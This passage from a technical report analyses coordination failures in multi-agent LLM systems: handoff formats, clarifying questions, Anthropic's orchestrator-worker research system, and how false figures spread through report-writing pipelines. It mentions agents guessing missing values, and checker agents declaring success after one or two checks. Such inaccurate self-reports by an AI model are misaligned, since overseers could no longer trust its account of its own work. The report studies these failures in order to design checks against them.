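Reid and colleagues also recommend instructing or training agents to ask about missing information, and logging what each agent inferred as well as what it received. In the travel example, the log might have included "traveller is an executive", which the travel manager could have recognised as wrong. They say communication failures are among the most common failures in these systems, and they rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical investments.

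### Experiments with structured and free-text handoffs

Experiments from 2026 support structure alone less strongly than that ranking suggests. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 48 artificial office tasks, such as granting IT access or approving payments. An orchestrator read a request with two mandatory requirements and some preferences, then wrote a handoff. Two workers proposed settings, and another agent merged the proposals into a decision.

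The researchers compared free text, structured data, and a list of requirements in a form that ordinary code could check against the decision. If the decision failed the check, the merging agent had one chance to repair it before the system stopped. The small model Qwen3-8B gave these results when nobody tampered with the messages:

| Handoff | Correct decision | Broke a requirement | No decision |
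|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured data | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Requirements checked by code | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |

Structure alone prevented three bad decisions in 48. The check prevented many more, but mainly by stopping the process, and it added few correct decisions. That would still improve a booking system, provided a person handles the stopped bookings.

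Two other models did slightly worse with the check. The share of runs that broke a requirement rose from 2.8% with structured data alone to 11.1% with the check for gpt-oss-20b, and from 8.3% to 16.7% for gemma-4-12b. The orchestrator had sometimes recorded a requirement wrongly, and the code then enforced the wrong version. The difference for each model is only three tasks in 36, too few to show that the check does harm. But the check can help less when a model rarely breaks requirements without it.

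In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how well phrases that limit the next agent's use of a fact, such as "for the coordinator only", survived a handoff. They scored survival from 0 (completely lost) to 1 (fully kept). With GPT-5-mini the score was 0.98 in free text and 0.94 in a schema with typed fields. With Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.94 to 0.85, while with DeepSeek-R1-32B it rose from 0.78 to 0.83. A simpler template that separated task facts from background scored at least 0.94 with all three models. The more elaborate schema was therefore not reliably better, even though it had a field meant for such limits.

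Two other papers give different reasons to prefer structured messages. In *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), tuning the agents' prompts with an optimiser improved systems by an average of 1.6 points with free-form messages, 2.4 with a few prescribed slots and 4.3 with a fixed set of fields. These figures suggest that structured systems are easier to improve, though they do not show which format scored highest overall. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compares five ways of passing on an agent's output and finds none that works well everywhere. Forwarding everything used many tokens and rarely gave the best result, while a short message could omit what the next agent needed. The paper favours a compact structured handoff.

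### When a field contains a guess

The travel form stops the process only if the chatbot leaves the airport field empty. If the chatbot guesses and enters the head-office airport, the form is complete and the booking goes ahead as before. The error is now harder to spot because the booking agent treats the entry as a fact.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) observe in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that language models given an unclear query often commit to one interpretation instead of asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this partly to training, which mainly rewards answering questions and gives models little practice in judging when to ask one.

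Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong values in a field listing who was allowed to see each fact. With correct values, two models revealed the protected fact in none of 48 cases and a third revealed it in 4. With the values reversed, the three models revealed it in 44, 38 and 35 cases, about as often as with no limit.

One defence is to require a source for every value. Chen and colleagues discarded any requirement whose supporting quotation did not appear word for word in the original request. The contractor's message names no departure airport, so this rule would catch most guesses at one. It could still miss a guess of Sydney, because the message contains that word and the chatbot could quote it as support.

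Telling the agents to ask clarifying questions is also less effective than it sounds. Li and colleagues found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model, rewarding each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer.

Good questions can help considerably. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when information about the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. *AM-Bench* estimates that if agents received the information they requested, they would succeed 5 points more often with missing information than with ambiguous information. The estimated gains are mainly in finishing the task, while constraint violations fall much less. By analogy, asking may do more to correct the airport than to keep the fare within the rules.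 Agents also asked at very different rates in different harnesses, so a deployer may be able to influence how often they ask.

Each question should also go to someone who can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer. On software tasks it matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The contractor knows the departure city but may not know which fares the company allows, so a question about the fare should go to the travel manager or the staff directory. The booking agent's question also reaches the chatbot first, and the chatbot could answer it with another guess. The form therefore needs a rule that only the contractor can supply the departure city.

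### When the form has no field for a need

A form has fields only for the information its designer expected. Suppose the contractor adds that the trip involves a demonstration unit with a large lithium battery, which the airline must approve. If the form has no field for this, the chatbot may leave it out, and the booking agent won't be able to tell from the completed form that anything is missing. A plain-text request would probably have included it. Even the original message doesn't fit the example's form well, because none of the four fields that Reid and colleagues list has room for the hotel, though the list may be only a sample.

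The designer could add a field for notes, but this brings back free text for the unusual needs that require the most care. A stricter design stops whenever the request contains something the form cannot hold. Chen and colleagues tried a set of checks, one of which looked for words of obligation, such as "must" and "only", that no recorded requirement covered. The checks refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. They could still miss the battery, because people often mention a need without such words.

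Showing the contractor the full itinerary before payment would catch some of what the form misses. The contractor knows the departure city and may notice that there is nothing in the itinerary about the battery. Chen and colleagues recommend such confirmation before irreversible actions but did not test it. Confirmation depends on the contractor reading the itinerary carefully, and a contractor who does not know the fare rules could still approve a business-class ticket.

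## An orchestrator and its workers in Anthropic's research system

An orchestrator can leave details out of an assignment, as the travel chatbot did, or divide the work badly among its workers. In June 2025, Anthropic described both kinds of failure in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an article about Claude's Research feature. The feature answers questions by searching the web, Google Workspace and other connected services. The article does not use STPA, so the control structure and the classification of failures below are this report's own. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can also run an orchestrator with workers.

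### From a question to a cited answer

In the Research feature, the orchestrator is called the "lead agent". It plans an approach to the user's question and saves the plan outside its context, the text the model can take into account at one time. The system truncates the context when it exceeds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the plan could otherwise be lost. The lead agent then creates workers and assigns each a part of the question.

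Each worker has its own context. It searches, judges the results, searches again where it finds gaps, and returns its findings. The lead agent waits for all the workers to finish, combines their findings and decides whether to create more workers. Once the lead agent has enough information, the system passes the documents and the report to a citation agent, which places the citations. The user then receives the finished report.

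Anthropic gives the example of a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent split the request among workers, which found the correct answers. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

### What the extra workers gain and cost

With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic does not give the underlying scores, so the improvement could be from 40 to 76 or from 10 to 19.

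Multi-agent systems also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Single agents used about 4 times as many, so multi-agent systems used nearly 4 times as many tokens as single agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives a figure of 3 to 10 times as many for equivalent tasks.

Much of the gain may come from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help devote enough tokens to a task. A fairer test would let the single agent use as many tokens as the group, though that many might not fit in one context.

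Running workers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, compared with the same system working in sequence. A group of agents is still often slower than one agent, as Anthropic noted in January 2026, because the group does so much more work. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on research agents that delegate, warns that redundant workers can inflate measured speedups. If three workers run at the same time and make ten searches each, the system appears to do thirty searches in the time of ten, but if two of the workers make identical searches, only twenty of the thirty add anything.

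Research is a favourable case for using an orchestrator and workers. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) listed the research system among the company's own agents that use workers. It also reported that in several enterprise deployments, a single agent that loaded extra instructions when needed frequently did better work than a group of agents and often cost less. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* that one unnamed customer measured about twice the speed with the single agent.

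### The control structure

The user can act on a wrong or incomplete answer, and the answer can cost more than it is worth. The hazards that lead to these losses are an unnoticed error or omission in the report and work that continues without improving the report.

| Who directs whom | Commands | Feedback | What the feedback lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers direct all the agents | Prompts, tools, limits | Test scores, records of how agents behave | The contents of users' conversations |
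| User directs lead agent | Question | Report with citations | Which topics nobody searched |
| Lead agent directs workers | Create a worker, assign a task | Findings, once the worker has finished | Progress so far, and what the worker left out |
| Worker directs search tools | Queries | Search results, error messages | Whether the thing it is looking for exists |
| Lead agent directs citation agent | Add citations | None, because the report goes to the user | Claims that no document supports |

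The last row shows a weakness that Anthropic does not report as a failure. In the process as described, a citation agent that finds a claim without a source cannot send the claim back for more research, though the actual software may allow this.

### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the failures into gaps (work that no agent does), overlaps (work that two agents both do), timing faults and missing feedback.

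| What happened | Fault | What the diagram shows | What needed observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead agent created 50 workers for a simple question. | Overlap | The number of workers has no limit. | How badly the lead agent judged the effort needed |
| The lead agent gave vague assignments, and workers repeated each other's searches or missed topics. | Overlap and gap | Only the assignments keep the workers apart. | How vague the assignments were |
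| Agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. | Missing feedback | No search result can prove that a source does not exist. | How long the agents kept trying |
| The lead agent could not steer workers while it waited for them. | Timing fault | Findings arrive only after a worker has finished. | How often this did harm |
| Agents chose content farms over academic papers. | Missing feedback | Findings may not reveal how good the sources are. | The preference itself |

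Assigning fifty workers to a simple question counts as an overlap because the question does not have fifty separate parts. In Anthropic's example, workers received the vague assignment "research the semiconductor shortage". One investigated the 2021 car industry chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Each worker's interpretation was reasonable, so the assignments were unsafe only in combination. Repetition wastes money and can also mislead the lead agent, which may treat the same finding from two workers as independent confirmation.

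An analyst could have found the steering problem from the diagram alone, since it has no arrow to a worker that is already running. The analyst could also have anticipated the first three failures by asking what happens when each command is too vague, too frequent or in force too long. The diagram does not show how often a particular model will fail in these ways. The preference for content farms was harder to foresee. An analyst might have predicted that a worker would rely on a poor source, but it took human testers to notice that the agents consistently chose pages written to rank highly in search engines. All of these judgements benefit from hindsight, as Leveson's analysis of the Überlingen collision did.

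Anthropic's engineers also watched simulated runs step by step, using the real prompts and tools. They saw agents keep working after getting enough results, write overly long queries and pick the wrong tools. These checks need to be repeated because small changes to the lead agent could change the workers' behaviour unpredictably.

In one early failure, agents distracted each other with too many updates, which is the opposite of missing feedback. In the system Anthropic describes, workers cannot coordinate with each other at all. This prevents the distraction, but it means only the lead agent can notice an overlap in their work.

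### The fixes as safety constraints

Anthropic's effort rules enforce the constraint that the number of workers and searches must suit the question. They are part of the prompt:

| Question | Workers | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 | No figure given |

Fifty workers making only three calls each would make 150 calls, 15 times the maximum for a simple question. However, the lead agent still has to recognise that a question is simple, and the top category has no upper limit. As with the travel form, limits enforced by software are firmer than rules in a prompt. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks among agents, caps the number of workers running at once, the rounds of assignments and the running time. But a cap can end a search before the answer is complete,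 so the report should include a notice to the user when this has happened.

A limit on tool calls stops a worker from searching forever, but reaching the limit does not show whether the source exists. Course slides from UT Austin add a budget and a stop rule to each assignment, such as stopping after 12 minutes. The assignment should also require the worker to report if it ran out of time, or the lead agent may conclude that there was nothing to find.

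The constraint that prevents duplicated and missing work is that each part of the question must have exactly one worker. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. This makes a worker more like a tool, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs.

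Even with good descriptions, the workers can miss part of the question, because three precise assignments can all omit the same topic. The lead agent also has to divide the question before anyone has researched it, when it may have no information that "the semiconductor shortage" could mean two different episodes. It can fill a gap in a later round, but only if the findings reveal it.

Workers with separate assignments can also duplicate effort. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a session in which four Claude Code workers were changing one codebase. Two had different tasks and files, yet each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before starting. Garg's remedy is to keep tasks together when they need the same understanding.

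Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, objects more broadly to delegation in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In its example, a worker helping to copy the game Flappy Bird builds a bird that neither looks nor moves like the original. Cognition argues that giving every worker the full original task would not be enough, because earlier conversation and tool results also affect what an assignment means. It recommends sharing complete records of the agents' work. That would reduce misunderstandings, but it would also fill the workers' contexts with material that separate contexts are meant to keep out.

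Checkpoints help enforce a different constraint, that a technical fault must not wipe out the work so far. Anthropic's system saves its state regularly and can resume from the point where an error occurred. The saved plan protects the lead agent in a similar way when its context overflows. In both cases the system restores the lead agent's process model along with any mistakes in it, so a lead agent that had wrongly marked a topic as covered would still treat it as covered after resuming.

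None of these measures lets the lead agent steer a running worker. In 2025 Anthropic had the lead agent wait for its workers because this simplified coordination, but expected better models to eventually justify a change. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), Claude Code ran workers in the background while results streamed back. The orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* also receives each worker's report as it finishes and can assign follow-up work while others continue. In one design from *Agents that Matter* (2026), the lead agent reads each worker's accumulated findings and sends short messages between rounds.

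Earlier feedback allows earlier corrections but introduces timing faults. A correction may arrive after the worker has finished, or the lead agent may base a new assignment on a finding that another worker is about to contradict.

### The worker's report on its own work

A research worker carries out the search and also writes the only report the lead agent gets about it. The lead agent therefore has no separate signal of failure like an aircraft's wheel sensor, which is separate from the brakes and can reveal that they have failed. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes the same reporting design, in which a worker "returns only the summary".

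A worker may report that it found no lawsuits against a company because there are none, because it used poor search terms, or because the court's website was down. The lead agent can receive the same sentence in all three cases.

Workers are useful largely because they leave things out. In an example from Anthropic, a worker looks up a customer's order and reduces more than 2,000 tokens of history to between 50 and 100. The main agent receives only the shortened version, which keeps its context clear but leaves it unable to check whether the worker dropped something important.

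The loss can also affect other workers. In Anthropic's example of a code review, a worker checking security finds a flaw in the login system that also matters to the worker checking the architecture. The finding has to pass through the orchestrator, which must recognise that it matters to both. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

When users complained that the research agents missed obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or broken tools until they added full tracing, a detailed record of each run. *SemaClaw* (2026) says of orchestrators in general that only a reconstruction of the whole run can show whether a failure began in the division of the task, in a worker or in the handoff.

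*SemaClaw*'s point is a reason to be cautious about studies that assign blame. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes most failures in four systems to the orchestrator, with a high of 79% in an information-retrieval system. The orchestrator was GPT-4o, a much older model. The study also used only two categories of failure, planning or routing errors by the orchestrator and tool errors by the worker, so there was no separate category for a detail lost in a summary.

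Sending the orchestrator everything is a poor solution. Twice, when Garg's orchestrator checked on its workers, the tool it used loaded a worker's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into its context. The text stayed there for every later step, competing with the information the orchestrator needed. The orchestrator later described these checks as a bigger problem than the duplicated work, but Garg had no measurements to confirm that.

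Anthropic suggests that workers save long outputs as files and send the lead agent a reference. This avoids losses from repeated copying and summarising, provided the lead agent opens the file when it needs the details. But the file contains only what the worker selected, so a deployer could add a short record, made by ordinary software, of the worker's queries, the pages it opened and any errors. In the lawsuit example, this record would show that the court's website had been down, and the lead agent would not need the whole transcript.

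A separate agent could also check the worker's findings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a critic that receives only the worker's output and the goal, so it cannot tell what the worker failed to search. The critic may also reject good work or pass bad work. Anthropic recommends giving such checkers their own tools and explicit tests, because they tend to declare success after one or two checks. It also notes that more capable orchestrators can increasingly judge workers' results without a separate checker, though they still need evidence.

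The research system's citation agent has access to the documents, so it could notice when a source does not support a claim. But if a worker missed a lawsuit, the report contains no claim about it for the citation agent to check.

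## How errors travel down a chain of report-writing agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) argues that a pipeline can make a false number harder to detect at each stage. In its example, a researcher agent reads Boeing's accounts and reports a cost of goods sold of $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent calculates from this that costs rose 8.3% in a year, a writer agent attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and a reviewer agent approves the report as well reasoned. None of the later agents can look the number up, because only the researcher has the accounts.

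### A simple model

A pipeline's final output can be wrong because a stage makes a new mistake or because it passes on an old one. Suppose a stage turns good input into bad output with probability *p*, and leaves bad input bad with probability *q*. If P(*k*) is the probability that stage *k*'s output is wrong, then

P(*k*) = *q*P(*k* − 1) + *p*(1 − P(*k* − 1)).

The table sets *p* and P(1) to 0.05. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real system.

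| Output of | Wrong if *q* = 0.9 | Wrong if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Stage 2 | 9% | 7% |
| Stage 3 | 13% | 8% |
| Stage 4 | 16% | 9% |
| A very long chain | 33% | 9% |

The error rate soon levels off if each stage repairs half the errors it receives, but it keeps climbing for many stages if each repairs only a tenth (*q* = 0.9). Even with *q* at 0.9, halving the rate of new mistakes to 2.5% would also bring the error rate at the fourth stage down to about 8%, so a designer can either reduce new mistakes or improve repair.

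In the model, an output is either right or wrong, and *p* and *q* are the same at every stage. The model also leaves out changes in how easy an error is to find, which Singh and Pawar set out to measure.

### Tracking 346 false figures

Singh and Pawar built the pipeline from four copies of a small model, gpt-4o-mini, each with different instructions. The researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, the analyst calculated changes and ratios, and the writer produced 300 to 500 words of prose. The reviewer checked only whether the text was internally consistent. Each agent received only the previous agent's text.

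A program introduced the errors by altering 346 numbers in the researcher's answers to 140 financial questions. It shifted dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. (The Boeing error, at 12.8%, is slightly smaller than any of the changes to dollar amounts.) Singh and Pawar then checked every stage for the false figures in two ways. A stronger model, gpt-4o, flagged suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

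| Output of | Found by gpt-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and the reviewer changed little. By the end, neither method could find 82 of the 346 errors. Some of those may have been harmless, because a writer limited to 500 words leaves numbers out. In a later run with a different model and no checks, about 39% of the false figures were missing from the final report. A missing figure can't mislead the reader directly, but a ratio calculated from it still can.

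Singh and Pawar also asked whether a better model could find the errors while they were still raw numbers. Detection ranged from 51.4% with Llama-3-70B to 87.0% with Qwen3.5-397B. All the models found false percentages more easily than false dollar amounts, because many wrong costs are plausible for a company of Boeing's size. Newer models may do better, especially if they learned the true figures in training, but a plausible error in a figure from unpublished accounts would still be hard to find without access to those accounts.

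### Checks at each handoff

The researchers describe the error's progress as a Markov process, in which the chance of each step depends only on the current state. The process has four states, in order: a raw fact ("costs were $71.2 billion"), a derived figure ("costs rose 8.3%"), part of a narrative about supply chains, and an invisible error in an approved report.

To measure the steps between states, Singh and Pawar placed a "gate" at each of the three handoffs, this time with all four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each gate was an ordinary program that compared numbers with reference values and attached a correction for the next agent. The gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, and they use these miss rates as the transition probabilities. They conclude that a deployer should add the first gate before the second and probably skip the third.

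The 10.7% caught at the third gate exaggerates how hard errors are to find in prose. The percentages appear to be shares of all 346 errors, including those that had already disappeared from the text. Only 24.6% of the false figures remained when the writer had finished, so the third gate caught about 43% of those still there. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second. Detection still gets worse along the chain, but much less steeply than the original percentages suggest.

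The formula for combining gates is also wrong here because the gates did not fail independently. Multiplying their three miss rates gives an expected 10.6% of errors missed by all the gates, but the actual share was 23.1%. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, and the other two raised the total only to 76.9%. All three used the same method, so they mostly missed the same figures, much as a checking agent can share the mistakes of the agent it checks.

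Even so, the gates together made a large difference to the final reports:

| | No checks | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without a false figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar take this as proof that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But no agent came after their final check to correct the errors it recorded, so it was bound to leave the report almost unchanged. A final check that could send a report back might do far better, since the program in the earlier experiment still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output.

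The gates made the reports less consistent, mainly because agents did not always use the corrections. In 87 of 266 interventions, the false number was removed but not replaced with the correct one, which left a gap in the argument. Only one intervention rejected a correct number. The evaluator that scored consistency also did not have the filings, so it could score a fluent report based on a false figure higher than an accurate one with a gap.

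### Where to put a single check

Every error in the experiment started with the researcher, so the results cover inherited errors (*q*) but not new ones (*p*). In real workflows, analysts also make arithmetic mistakes and writers invent causes. A gate after the researcher comes too early to catch either, and a gate that only compares numbers would not flag an invented cause such as the supply chain disruptions.

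The simple model can include new errors. With *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.9, the fourth stage is wrong 16% of the time without a check. The table shows the results with one check added, assuming that the pipeline corrects every error the check finds.

| Position of the check | Final output wrong if the check finds everything | Final output wrong with the gates' published catch rates |
|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 13% | 14% |
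| After stage 2 | 9% | 12% |
| After stage 3 | 5% | 15% |

A perfect check works best late, because it removes the mistakes of every stage before it. With the published catch rates, the best place for a check is after the analyst. If the researcher were wrong 20% of the time instead of 5%, the first position would be slightly better, with an error rate of 16% compared with 17% for the second. These figures are illustrative too, but they show that a deployer needs to know where errors start as well as where they are easiest to find.

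Singh and Pawar's broader rule is to check a claim just before a step that makes it harder to verify. In a branching pipeline, that means checking where parallel results merge. They also recommend checking before an agent writes anything to lasting memory, since every agent that later reads it could inherit any error it contains.

### No path back to the accounts

Singh and Pawar do not use STPA, so the following application of it is new. The loss is that a reader makes a bad decision because of the report, and the hazard is that an approved report contains a false figure. It is therefore an unsafe control action for the reviewer to approve the report when a figure in it differs from the accounts.

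| Agent | Information about the company | What the agent can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Company filings | Figures against the filings | |
| Analyst | Researcher's text | Its own arithmetic | Whether the researcher copied the figures correctly |
| Writer | Analyst's text | Whether the prose matches the analysis | Whether the analysis rests on true figures |
| Reviewer | Writer's text | Whether the report agrees with itself | Any figure or cause in the report |

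Every stage after the first treats its input as true feedback about the company, although it is only another agent's account. The reviewer's process model contains a cost of $71.2 billion because the report under review is its only source on the subject. Given that process model, approving the report is the right decision, just as shutting off the engines was the right decision given the Mars Polar Lander's process model. Careful work by the analyst makes the error harder to detect, because correct arithmetic on a false figure gives the reviewer two numbers that agree.

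Like the travel agents, the reviewer would pass a test on its own. The control diagram does reveal the problem, because no arrow runs from the filings to any agent after the researcher. The missing path leads to four safety constraints:

- The reviewer must not approve a figure that nobody has compared with the filings.
- Every figure must carry a reference to the page it came from, including the inputs to each calculation.
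- If a check finds a false figure, the next stage must not start until the pipeline has replaced it.
- A final check must be able to stop the report or return it to an agent that has the filings.

The experiment's end check violated the last of these because it received feedback about the errors but could not issue a command in response. The page references resemble Chen and colleagues' rule of discarding requirements without a matching quotation, and would let even a late check start from the original fact. Singh and Pawar did not test references or structured handoffs, so it is unclear whether the agents would keep them intact or how many errors these measures would prevent.

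### When later agents correct mistakes

Later agents in a chain can reduce errors as well as add them. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three agents answer general knowledge questions in turn. Every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, so it could draw on its own knowledge instead of relying on the last agent's version. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Across all the chains, agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims tracked from one answer to the next and made 7.3% worse.

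But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, compared with 0.792 for a single agent. Agents had deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2% of the claims, so part of the improvement came from including fewer claims.

The order of the models may also explain the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score exactly equals the average for agents in first position, and Llama-3-70B's exactly equals the average for agents in third position, so it seems that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third. The score could therefore have fallen because Llama writes more cautious answers, regardless of what earlier agents wrote. Running the chain in the opposite order would separate the two explanations.

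In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to a planner, an executor and a critic. The planner proposed an answer rather than a plan, and the other two could keep or change it. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure.

In these results, later agents also corrected many of the earlier errors. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o as planner was wrong 40.5% of the time, but only about 16% of the final answers were wrong. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, 7.4% of first answers were wrong, which left the later agents few easy mistakes to fix, and about 7.2% of final answers were still wrong.

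Barrak counts an answer that is wrong at all three stages as the planner's error, which favours the conclusion about planners. The executor and critic also had the question and could have answered it correctly. The later agents in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had no such opportunity.

Barrak credits structured handoffs with large gains, including a rise from 61.4% to 97.6% on programming questions when Claude Sonnet 4 filled all three roles. The handoffs can't explain most of that rise, because Claude received nothing from another agent when it was the planner, yet it was wrong on only 3.9% of these questions in that role, compared with 46.5% when it answered them alone. A difference in the prompts or in how the software parsed the answers is a more likely cause.

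### Predicting how far an error will spread

Measuring *q* for a whole pipeline means running the whole pipeline with errors in it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose REPA, a method that starts from individual agents. They run a task with and without a planted error, and another model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From these scores they estimate how strongly each agent responds to an error, then combine the estimates along the workflow.

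In a simple chain with one kind of error, the fractions of the difference that each agent passes on multiply. If three agents passed on 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 of the difference they received, the final output would contain 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 of the original difference. REPA uses matrices instead of single numbers because one kind of error can turn into another and an agent can receive several inputs.

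Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models and six workflows. The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean every case was in the right order. A regression directly from the planted error to the final output averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of about 0.23 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is therefore more useful for finding the most vulnerable arrangement than for estimating how often a system will fail.

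A false statement in the input shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Agents that received the correct question could apparently outweigh or correct another agent's mistake. The researcher's figures in Singh and Pawar's pipeline are closer to a shared input, since every later step depends on them.

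Connections among agents can also spread an error faster. In the model from *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an agent becomes more likely to adopt a false claim each time another agent repeats it. If one repetition had a 30% chance of persuading the agent, two independent ones would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²). An error moves through a chain one agent at a time, while an agent in a dense group may receive it from several others at once. This may partly explain why, of the accuracy drops that Yu and colleagues highlight, the smallest was in a feedback workflow (from 0.34 to 0.28) and the largest was in a mesh (from 0.38 to 0.08).

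REPA can also help decide where to intervene. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and used REPA to look for that agent. They found the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% when they chose the agent whose output had changed most. In another experiment, they gave retrieved documents only to an agent that REPA had selected. Accuracy was on average 19 points higher than with no documents, and token use rose by 16%. Giving documents to every agent used far more tokens and was not consistently more accurate, though it was clearly more accurate with one of the three models. These results suggest that a deployer may not have to connect every stage to the source if the right stage has access.

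### Error amplification in different arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. Designers who choose an orchestrator over separate agents sometimes cite these figures, which are not failure rates.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent group on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. "Independent" agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In centrally coordinated groups, an orchestrator directed the agents and checked their work. The last column below is calculated from the average success rates.

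| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Peers who debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator with links between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues define the amplification figure as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the agents' text. They separately report a ratio of failure rates, which is about 1.1 to 1.3. No arrangement could have failed twice as often as a single agent, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time.

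The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the same paper reports a 0% rate of coordination failures for them. Amplification alone also did not significantly predict system performance once the analysis included other measures, such as efficiency.

A calculation in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows how large a true increase in failures could be. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a task, each part is wrong with probability *p*, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most *n* times *p*. If four agents are each wrong 5% of the time, the task would fail 18.5% of the time, 3.7 times as often as a single agent. An orchestrator that found and fixed three quarters of the errors would reduce this to 4.9%.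 *Biological Motifs* cites the 17.2 and 4.4 alongside this result, but a 17.2-fold increase in failures would require at least 18 agents, and the main experiments used no more than four.

The same study offers better evidence that orchestrators catch mistakes. Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and in 8.3% under an orchestrator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Yet the orchestrated groups solved no more tasks on average than a single agent, and the results depended heavily on the task. Orchestration raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. It cut the rate from 56.8% to 28.2% on a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before. None of the four group arrangements was a pipeline like Singh and Pawar's, so the amplification figures do not measure how errors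 behave in one.

The strongest models in the main experiments were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues also tested their predictions on newer models, but only for web research, and they predicted success rates rather than error amplification. There seems to be no independent replication of the 17.2 and 4.4 figures. Newer models could change the comparison considerably, because the study's most robust finding was that extra agents help less, and can do harm, once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks.

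## What records of failed runs show about coordination

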